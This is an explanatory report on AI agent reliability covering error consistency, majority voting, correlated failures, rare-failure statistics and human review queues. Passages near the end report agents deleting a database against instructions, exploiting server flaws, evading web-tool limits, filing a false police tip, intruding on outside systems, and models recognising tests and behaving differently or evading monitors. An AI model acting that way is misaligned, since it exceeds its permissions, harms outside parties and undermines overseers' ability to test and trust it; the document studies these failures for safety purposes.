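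Part of the disagreement was about the word "incoherent". Most readers take an incoherent agent to be one that can't stick to a plan, but the paper measured only whether errors differ between runs. In the discussion under RobertM's post, a co-author conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses "coherence" differently, to mean how well a model's stated preferences fit together. A small version of GPT-5.4 with reasoning on did better on that measure than the standard version with reasoning off.

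RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis on model size, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that incoherence clearly increased with intelligence in two of the three kinds of evidence. Those two are the experiment with tiny optimisers and a survey in which a handful of people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The third kind gave mixed results, and it is the only one that measures errors in full-sized language models. RobertM's argument is more convincing. The evidence supports the weaker claim that making models larger does not reliably make their errors more consistent, and Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship as inconsistent.

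Sohl-Dickstein called the link between reasoning length and random errors extremely robust, and RobertM accepted that the paper could fairly have reported it. But the link doesn't show that long reasoning causes random errors, because models also reason longer on harder questions. The comparison between runs of the same question only partly removes this problem. For some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer while a long argument can support several, in which case longer runs would vary more whichever model wrote them.

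Hägele and colleagues' own results give another reason to doubt that longer reasoning itself increases error-incoherence. When they gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4.

Similar correlations have misled people before. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 9,374 coding-agent runs, in which the familiar link between long runs and failure reversed once they accounted for task difficulty. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examined how models' own values distort their estimates, found that longer reasoning by Claude Opus 4.7 was associated with less distortion on eight of nine questions. The paper warns against concluding that longer reasoning helps, because the model's first written estimate seemed to influence both the length and the distortion. An overseer can reasonably expect more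 random failures on tasks that usually take many steps, but has much less reason to expect that cutting the reasoning short would prevent them.

The most serious objection came from RobertM, who argued that the paper assumes AIs won't deceive people by behaving well during testing and pursuing their own goals later. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the framework easily covers such AIs, because consistently bringing about an outcome nobody wanted is bias.

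The measurement can miss bias that the definition includes. Thirty runs on a benchmark can reveal only the bias that appears on that benchmark, so they would miss an AI that waits until the tests are over to misbehave. Random failures don't rule out a hidden purpose either. An agent that deliberately sabotages one run in ten, chosen at random, has the same error-incoherence as agent B, because the calculation uses only the outcomes. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs tasks with a clear right answer and supports few confident conclusions about hidden goals.

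RobertM pointed out that a model may fail consistently because it lacks an ability, as the small optimisers did, rather than because it has a wrong goal. Agent A might misread foreign invoices because it has never learned to convert currencies. The experiments therefore support a forecast about the pattern of failures on long tasks, but they are weak evidence about whether a capable AI would pursue a goal of its own.

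Errors that look random may also have different causes. The LessWrong post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look up something it needed, or weigh its values wrongly. It proposes repeating the crucial fact just before the decision to see whether the error goes away. The post predicts that lost information explains most of the variance on long tasks, but reports no experiment.

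### Voting over repeated runs

Voting works well against random errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same.

Taking a majority vote differs from averaging in that it returns the most common answer, so it can remove an error completely or make it permanent. If there are only two possible answers and the runs are independent, the chances of a correct result are:

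| Single run | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If there are only two possible answers and a model is right less than 50% of the time, extra runs make the majority vote less accurate. Voting can still help when there are many possible wrong answers and the runs scatter among them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, notes that if a model is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote as long as no single wrong answer is as common. Its example is PaLM, an older Google model, which scored 56.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with one answer each, and 74.4% with a vote over 40 runs.

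The benefit of voting depends on whether wrong answers match, and reasoning seems to make them match more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else. Each model answered every question in five benchmarks eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a ten-option test, the chance of a match rose from 59% to 77%.

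This did not make voting noticeably less useful overall, because a second effect roughly cancelled it out. With reasoning on, the models were also right more often, and the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell by a factor of 2.7. Althoubi also tried seven methods of giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident, on eight models, and found no combination that reliably beat a plain majority vote.

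At first sight, this conflicts with the finding that longer reasoning goes with more random errors. But Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared long and short runs of models that were all reasoning. The error-incoherence of a multiple-choice question also depends on two things that reasoning changes. If each run gives one answer and the error is measured in squares, it equals

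½ × [1 + p − (1 − p)C],

where C is the chance that two wrong answers match. When all wrong answers are the same, C is 1 and the formula gives p again. Reasoning raises p, which increases error-incoherence, and raises C, which reduces it, so the net effect can go either way.

An agent's actions are harder to combine than answers to a question. A company can have three copies of agent B each propose an entry for an invoice and then post the majority version, but it can't let all three pay the supplier and vote afterwards. Hägele and colleagues say their own remedy is often impractical when actions change the world, because nobody can undo the changes between attempts. The copies can vote on each action before it takes effect, but this multiplies the computation and helps only when they face the same situation.

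### Agreement is weak evidence of being right

If repeated runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so an overseer can find random errors without knowing the right answer. Agreement is harder to interpret. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), when an agent took at most two different sequences of actions across repeated runs of a task, its answers were right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it took four or more.

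The relationship reversed on the hard tasks. Of 61 cases in which an agent behaved consistently on a hard task, the scoring program marked 52 as wrong. By the paper's count, about 70% of those were genuine cases of an agent committing to a wrong answer. An overseer who accepted every consistent result without checking would miss these errors, which occur on the tasks where a check is most useful.

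Automatic detectors that compare answers have the same weakness. Althoubi reports that Tan and colleagues tested a detector that treats differences in meaning between answers as a sign of error. Its AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for errors that were the same in all fifteen samples.

The only way to find consistent errors is to compare results with something outside the agent. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that even unlimited voting leaves an error rate equal to the share of questions on which the most common answer is wrong, and that agreement alone can't reveal this share. Testing the agent on cases with known answers can show how large it is. For invoices, a clerk could independently enter a sample that includes some in each currency, then compare the entries with the agent's.

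### Errors that every copy shares

If a company installs fifty copies of agent A, all fifty will fail on foreign invoices, and two copies that check each other's work will agree on the wrong amount. Copies of agent B will make their mistakes on different invoices, so a second copy would catch most of the first one's errors.

Using different models gives only limited protection against consistent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that a single model's wrong answers are also more concentrated when the model is larger or built for reasoning.

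*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how shared errors can limit majority voting. Fifteen models answered multiple-choice questions on the subject, and at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. But those that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows in a statistical model that shared errors leave a minimum error rate that even a very large committee can't get below. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that simultaneous failures can also be far more common than the average correlation between pairs of models suggests.

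Consistent errors can also concentrate harm on one group. A and B each enter 100 invoices a week wrongly, but A's mistakes all fall on foreign suppliers, who never get the right payment, while B's are spread across all suppliers. A consistent error is also easier to exploit. If an agent always pays twice when an invoice has a certain layout, a dishonest supplier who discovers this can use that layout every week, but could do little with double payments that happen at random.

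### Auditing an error that does not come back

One replay is enough to reproduce one of A's failures. With B, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure has to replay the invoice 29 times, since the chance of 29 replays without a failure is 0.9²⁹, or just under 0.05. Testing a repair takes as many replays, because an unrepaired B would still get through 28 in a row about 5% of the time. An exact replay from recorded random draws and tool replies can't test a repair, because the agent will take a new path after a change to the prompt or the model.

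The record of a failed run is often more useful than a replay. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. The faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. An auditor can therefore learn a good deal about a random failure without reproducing it, if the harness saved everything the agent read and did. The auditor should start reading well before the failure became visible.

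### When variation is useful

Some work benefits from variety. Someone who asks for five slogans doesn't want the same one five times, and an agent searching for a proof or a new drug gains little by repeating an approach that has just failed. A person or a test then picks out the good results, so a poor attempt wastes only the time and money spent on it.

Variation can also be part of doing the job correctly. If a company uses an agent to choose which suppliers' invoices to inspect, the choice should vary from week to week in a way the suppliers can't predict. If the agent were consistent, suppliers would soon learn which invoices it never checks. The overseer can't know in advance which invoices the agent will pick, but can know that it will inspect 5% of them and that each has the same chance of being picked.

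## Rare severe failures and the limits of testing

Success rates, consistency scores and error-incoherence treat all failed runs alike, whether the agent misspelled a supplier's name or wiped the company's accounts. Rabanser and colleagues cite two serious failures. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An overseer also needs to know how bad a failure can be and how much testing it takes to show that the worst ones are rare enough.

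### Two agents with the same expected loss

The expected loss of a run is the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity. Suppose agent C overpays by $10 on one invoice in ten, and agent D pays $100,000 to a fraudster on one invoice in 100,000. Both have an expected loss of $1 per invoice.

At 1,000 invoices a week, C costs the company about $1,000 every week, which it can budget for. D costs nothing in most weeks, but on average it costs $100,000 in one week out of every 100. A company with $50,000 in the bank can afford C, but D would eventually bankrupt it.

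In theory, the variance distinguishes D from C, since D's losses have a standard deviation of $316 per invoice, compared with $3 for C. But a tester who runs D on 1,000 invoices has a 99% chance of seeing no loss, and would then report zero for both the average loss and the variance. Variance also doesn't distinguish gains from losses. An agent that loses $317 on half of its invoices and saves $315 on the other half has the same expected loss as D and almost the same variance, but it never loses more than $317 on one invoice.

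Conditional value at risk looks only at the bad end. It is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, and it depends heavily on what counts as a case:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per invoice | $1 | $1 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of invoices | $10 | $20 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.001% of invoices | $10 | $100,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | $53,400 | $236,000 |

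The worst 5% of 100,000 invoices is 5,000 invoices, so their average combines D's single disaster with 4,999 harmless invoices. To see the danger, an overseer has to look at a much smaller share of invoices, or at a period long enough for a disaster to be likely.

Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to check each run of an agent for rule violations, such as exposing personal data. The worst violation in a run gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is 1 minus the expected loss, which is the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations. An agent with minor violations (severity 0.25) on 4% of its runs scores 0.99, and so does one with disastrous violations (severity 1) on 1% of them. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. But the safety score is also an average and can hide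 them, so an overseer should look at frequency and severity separately.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent has made n independent runs without a severe failure. If the chance of one is p per run, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for p at the value that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

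For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, and 3/n is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

After 300 runs without a severe failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 30,000 it is about 1 in 10,000. These figures use the approximation 3/n, where n is the number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, which is too few for the approximation. The exact formula gives a bound of 45% if all five runs are clean. If one severe failure occurs in n runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 for a bound of 1 in 10,000.

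A severe failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs may still be far too high. At that rate, a fleet of agents making 100,000 runs a day would have about ten severe failures a day. To show that the fleet will average less than one a year, testers would need about 110 million runs without a severe failure, which is three years of the fleet's work. In general, ruling out an average of one failure per period takes three times as many failure-free test runs as the fleet makes in that period.

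### Targets in aviation and industry

According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Industrial plants use the IEC 61508 standard for systems such as the one that shuts down a reactor vessel when the pressure gets too high. The standard's strictest level, SIL 4, has a range of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for systems that rarely have to act, and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for systems that work continuously. Rabanser and colleagues give a different limit for SIL 4, a failure probability below 10⁻⁵.

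The table below adds 99.999%, the stricter end of the range that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave for agents working alone, and uses the rule of three to show how much failure-free testing each target requires:

| Target | Highest tolerated rate | Testing without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, at 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 runs | 300,000 runs |
| SIL 4, systems that rarely act | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
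| SIL 4, continuous operation | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |
| Catastrophic errors in aviation | 1 in a billion hours | 340,000 years |

These rates are not directly comparable because the industrial and aviation targets count only dangerous failures, while any failed task, even a harmless one, lowers an agent's success rate. The units also differ. The aviation target is set per flight hour, so an agent whose runs take ten minutes would have to fail catastrophically less than once in 6 billion runs to match it. Few agents need to be that safe. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends IEC 61508 as a model partly because it ties the target to the harm a failure would do.

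### Why longer testing does not solve the problem

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli explain why testing cannot verify the strictest reliability targets. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

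Testers could also extrapolate from the progress programmers make as they remove bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

Redundancy can make failures much rarer if the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails once in a million executions, and the system takes a majority vote every second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance of failure could be as high as 1% per hour. Only a test can show which is true, and it would take as long as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli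 cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict.

Agents are easier to test than flight computers in one way: a company can run many copies at once. A thousand copies could complete 30,000 ten-minute runs in five hours. But somebody also has to check whether each run went right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than the run itself. Testing can therefore support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for an invoice agent, at some expense, but not 1 in a billion. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly describes the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest".

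Safety engineers fill part of this gap with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. NASA says it uses formal methods because such low failure rates are impossible to measure. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that these methods are practical only if engineers design the system for them, and that reliability analysis requires the system to have few interacting components.

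A large language model has no such simple structure, and nobody can fully specify what it means to handle an invoice correctly. Engineers could still prove that a small part of the harness never releases a payment above $10,000, whatever the model writes. That limit would cut agent D's expected loss from $1 per invoice to 10 cents, although the agent would be no less likely to pay a fraudster.

### Forecasting from the worst test results

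When tests find no failures, a tester can learn more by measuring how close each one came to failing. Two prompts may both get a harmless answer even though one has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a one in a hundred chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For a specific text, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the model to write the text.

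The method gives each prompt a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability. For the ten highest scores, it then fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line for many kinds of data. Extending the line gives an estimate of the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

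For example, suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth worst has 10⁻⁶. From the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000, the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, each further factor of ten reduces it by another third, to 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

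Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on 2024 Claude models, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

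They also forecast whether any of a large number of system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) would lead the model to choose a harmful action, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in a multiple-choice question. When the harmful choice had a probability of 50% or less under every test prompt, the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

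An agent can delete a database by many routes, so the probability that it will do so is much harder to calculate than the probability of a fixed sentence. The tester would have to estimate it by repeating each task. Jones and colleagues tried this with ordinary text answers, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. A million agent runs would cost far more, although testers could stop repeating the tasks that clearly aren't among the worst.

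The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same mix as prompts in deployment, and that the ten worst are extreme enough to show the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. The method applies only to behaviour the tester has already thought of, because the tester has to define it before measuring its probability.

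### When clean runs prove less than they seem to

The rule of three applies only to independent runs, and repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. Suppose a tester runs an agent 100 times on each of 300 invoices without a failure. If the agent's failures are random, like B's, this counts as 30,000 runs. If they are consistent, like A's, the repetitions add nothing, and the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The tester doesn't know which kind of failure to expect, so the safe choice is to count invoices rather than runs.

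Copies of an agent that share a fault can all fail at the same time. If a fleet making 100,000 runs a day mishandles the date 29 February, it has no such failures for four years and then 100,000 in one day. The average is 68 a day, but a test of 30,000 runs on any other date would find none. Pan, Hong and Xie's *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. It concludes that engineers can't simply multiply the agents' separate failure probabilities to find the chance that they all fail at once. Butler and Finelli gave the same warning about programs.

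The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. If a new type of invoice makes up 1% of next year's work but was absent from the test, the agent could fail on every invoice of that type. Its failure rate could then be as high as 1 in 100, even after 30,000 test runs without a failure.

Updates create a similar problem. Pan and colleagues argue that a change to the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow may invalidate earlier test results, and that engineers should retest whatever the change affects. A fleet making 100,000 runs a day completes 30,000 within about seven hours of an update, but any failures in those hours affect customers.

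Finally, a clean record may contain failures that nobody noticed. If checkers catch a share d of severe failures, the chance that n runs show none is (1 − dp)ⁿ, and the bound becomes 3/(dn). Checkers who catch half of the failures need twice as many runs for the same bound, and in practice they rarely know what share they catch.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases of its Claude models acting on real systems in unintended ways. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal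 real-world impact.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form, claiming to be a witness who had seen someone matching the description, although the website contained no description.

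According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A test that counted violations of those instructions might have passed this run. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, so the run would have counted as failure-free for ten weeks.

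Searching for more serious cases can involve hundreds of millions of records. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. A search of about 141,000 records found three of the incidents but missed a set of records that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records from many kinds of work. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

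The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the records scanned. That figure makes the behaviour look far rarer than it is, because few of the runs offered an opportunity for it. All seven took place in tests from one outside partner, with internet access open by mistake and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Anthropic built a simulated version of such a test, in which the model from the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

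The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

It therefore helps to split the probability of a rare failure in two:

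P(failure) = P(conditions) × P(failure under those conditions).

A few dozen runs can give a rough estimate of the second factor if testers know which conditions to create. The first factor depends on how often those conditions arise in use, such as how often someone leaves a test environment connected to the internet, which testing the model can't reveal. Anthropic's testers also didn't know which conditions to create. Before the incidents, they had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, and their checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They have since added a test of this kind.

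### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is becoming harder to defend. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. If an agent avoids a harmful action only when it detects a test, more test runs of the same kind don't lower the bound on its failure rate in real use.

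An agent that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying that rate to real systems.

Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in the real incident, repeatedly writing that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence it had seen and reran the model from points in the record. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its written belief that it was in a simulation was therefore a poor guide to how it would act without that belief. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed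 this incident because, based on that reasoning, they judged that nothing real was at stake.

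## How variable work slows human review

Because tests can't rule out rare severe failures, the usual safeguard is to have a person approve an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. How much work this creates depends heavily on how predictable the agent is. Suppose a clerk needs 10 minutes to check an invoice. Checking only agent A's 100 foreign invoices takes about 17 hours a week, but checking all 1,000 of agent B's takes 167 hours, more than four clerks can do in a 40-hour week.

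Even with enough clerks, invoices may wait a long time because they don't always arrive when a clerk is free. The wait depends on both how much work there is and how much it varies.

### The average wait for a reviewer

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, starts from utilisation, the share of a reviewer's available time that incoming work takes up. If 4.8 actions an hour need approval and each takes 10 minutes to review, utilisation is 80%. Kingman's approximation, from 1961, gives the average wait before a review begins:

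average wait ≈ u/(1 − u) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × average review time,

where u is utilisation, cₐ is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals, and cₛ is that of the review times. The approximation is best when the reviewer is almost fully busy. If actions arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate, cₐ² is 1. The formula is then exact for a single reviewer, and queueing theorists call it the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula.

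With random arrivals and reviews that average 10 minutes, the average waits in minutes are:

| Utilisation | Constant review times (cₛ² = 0) | cₛ² = 1 | cₛ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 90% | 45 | 90 | 225 |
| 95% | 95 | 190 | 475 |

At 80% utilisation, for example, u/(1 − u) is 4. The wait is then 4 × ½ × 10 = 20 minutes if every review takes the same time, and 4 × 2½ × 10 = 100 minutes if cₛ² = 4, although the reviewer does the same amount of work in both cases.

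When a new action arrives, the reviewer is busy with probability u. If so, the action waits an average of R for the current review to finish. It also waits for the actions already in the queue. Their average number is the arrival rate times the average wait W, and u is the arrival rate times the average review time, so reviewing them takes an average of u × W. Therefore W = uR + uW, which gives W = u/(1 − u) × R.

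Variation in review times lengthens waits by increasing R, the average time left in the current review when an action arrives and the reviewer is busy. If every review takes 10 minutes, R is 5 minutes. If nine reviews in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 55, the average is still 10 minutes, but long reviews fill 55% of the reviewer's working time. An action that arrives while the reviewer is busy therefore has a 55% chance of arriving during a long review. R rises to about 16 minutes, and the average wait at 80% utilisation rises from 20 minutes to 65.

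### How agents add to the variation

If checking a run takes time in proportion to its length, the ordinary variation between successful runs adds little to the wait for review. The typical spread in Smékal's cost experiment, a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, corresponds to a cₛ² of about 0.09. At 80% utilisation and an average review time of 10 minutes, the wait is then 22 minutes, compared with 20 if every review took the same time. The earlier list of ten running times, which includes one 54-minute run, has the same average but a cₛ² of 2.16, which would raise the wait to 63 minutes. A reviewer who can quickly recognise and reject a stuck run avoids most of this increase.

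Agents can also lengthen the queue by finishing in bursts. Suppose a company starts ten agents every 125 minutes, all ten finish together, and each result takes exactly 10 minutes to review. Utilisation is 80%, as before, but the last result waits 90 minutes and the average wait is 45. If the same results arrived one at a time, 12½ minutes apart, none would wait. For irregular bursts, Kingman's formula gives a rough estimate of the average wait. If cₐ² is 4 and cₛ² is 1, it is 100 minutes, compared with 40 for random arrivals.

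When agents start together, variation in running time can spread out their results so that they don't all arrive at once. But a company whose agents always take the same time can space the results evenly by starting the agents 12½ minutes apart. If running times are unpredictable, no start schedule can guarantee even spacing.

### When AI saves time but lengthens the wait

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the same formula to show how AI can reduce the average human time per task and still make tasks wait longer. In their model, a person can either do a task by hand or spend a fixed time reviewing an AI's draft. Longer reviews catch more errors, with diminishing returns. If an error gets through, the person later has to correct it, so the human time for a task done with AI is

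review time + correction time (only if an error got through).

In their example, a task takes an hour on average by hand, with a squared coefficient of variation of 0.10. Reviewing a draft takes half an hour. An error gets through 15% of the time and then takes an average of 2 hours 20 minutes to correct. The average human time falls to 0.85 hours, but its squared coefficient of variation rises to 1.25. These are the average waits if one person does all the work and tasks arrive at random:

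| Tasks an hour | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 105 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 0.9 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes |

AI therefore shortens the wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour. The general condition for a shorter wait is

(1 + c_AI²)/(1 + c_hand²) < (T_hand/T_AI)² × (1 − u_AI)/(1 − u_hand),

where T is the average human time per task. The left side is how much AI increases the variation, here 2.25/1.10 = 2.05. The right side is how much of an increase the queue can tolerate. At 0.5 tasks an hour it is 1.59, which is too little, and at 0.9 it is 3.25. A small saving of time is worth more to a busy person because it moves the queue away from overload.

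The wait does not include the time spent on the task itself, which is 9 minutes shorter on average with AI. In this example, AI adds at most about 10 minutes to the average wait, so the average time from arrival to completion is at most about a minute longer with AI than by hand. The longer wait still matters for approvals, because the agent, and perhaps a supplier, must wait until the reviewer gets to the action.

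AI can also stop a queue from growing without limit. When 1.1 tasks arrive an hour, one person working by hand falls further behind every day. Bartolucci and Vivo show that, at that rate, the queue becomes stable if AI takes on more than 61% of the tasks. Above 1.18 tasks an hour, the queue keeps growing even if AI takes on every task. The benefit depends on total human time, including corrections, so an AI that drafts in seconds may not help at all. If customers or another department have to fix the errors, the team's records will overstate how much the AI helps.

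All of this comes from a model, not field data. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers to illustrate the effect, and they treat a later correction as part of the original task rather than a separate job that rejoins the queue. They suggest that organisations record how much human time each task takes, including any correction. The variation will be hardest to measure, because it depends on rare, very long cases.

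### Why busy reviewers check less

An overloaded reviewer may check less without being careless. Bartolucci and Vivo consider a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of checking and of missed errors. If the reviewer spends t hours on an action, this cost is

θt + Kπe^(−κt).

The first minute of checking an action is worthwhile only if π is greater than θ/(κK), where π is the chance that the action contains an error, κ measures how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss if the error gets through. θ is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else in the queue.

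Suppose a missed error costs $1,000 and κ is 4, which means that every ten minutes of checking removes about half of the remaining risk. When the queue is short, an hour of the reviewer's time costs $60, and anything with more than a 1.5% chance of error is worth checking. When the queue is long, that hour costs $600 in delays, and the threshold rises to 15%. An invoice with a 10% chance of error would get 28 minutes of checking on a quiet day and none on a busy one. If the possible loss is $100,000, the busy-day threshold is only 0.15%, so the rule still protects severe cases, provided the reviewer can identify them.

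The threshold can also rise when the work becomes riskier. In one of their examples, high-risk drafts become more common and take longer to review. The added congestion raises the threshold from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer lets more doubtful drafts through at the same time as more of them arrive.

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) also find that the threshold for sending a case to a person should rise as the backlog grows. But when the AI becomes less reliable for a while, the threshold should fall, letting the queue grow until the AI recovers. This is compatible with Bartolucci and Vivo's result, though it seems to contradict it, because Wang and Rachev's threshold applies to a risk score produced by the AI system, and the same score means a higher real risk during a bad period. Their bad periods are also temporary, whereas Bartolucci and Vivo compare lasting conditions.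 Wang and Rachev prove that if too much work arrives or the AI is unreliable too often, no rule can maintain the safety standard without an endlessly growing queue.

Some evidence of this behaviour comes from patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. A study cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) found that after a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and on average those patents were less likely to be valid. Promotion may change other things about an examiner's work, but the result fits the prediction that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time for each case.

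### Approvals that come too late

Adding reviewers shortens the wait by more than one might expect. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling agents while they run, treats the people who handle escalations as a queue with several servers. An escalation here means passing an action to a person for a decision. With random arrivals and review times whose squared coefficient of variation is 1, the average wait is

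P(wait)/(capacity − arrival rate),

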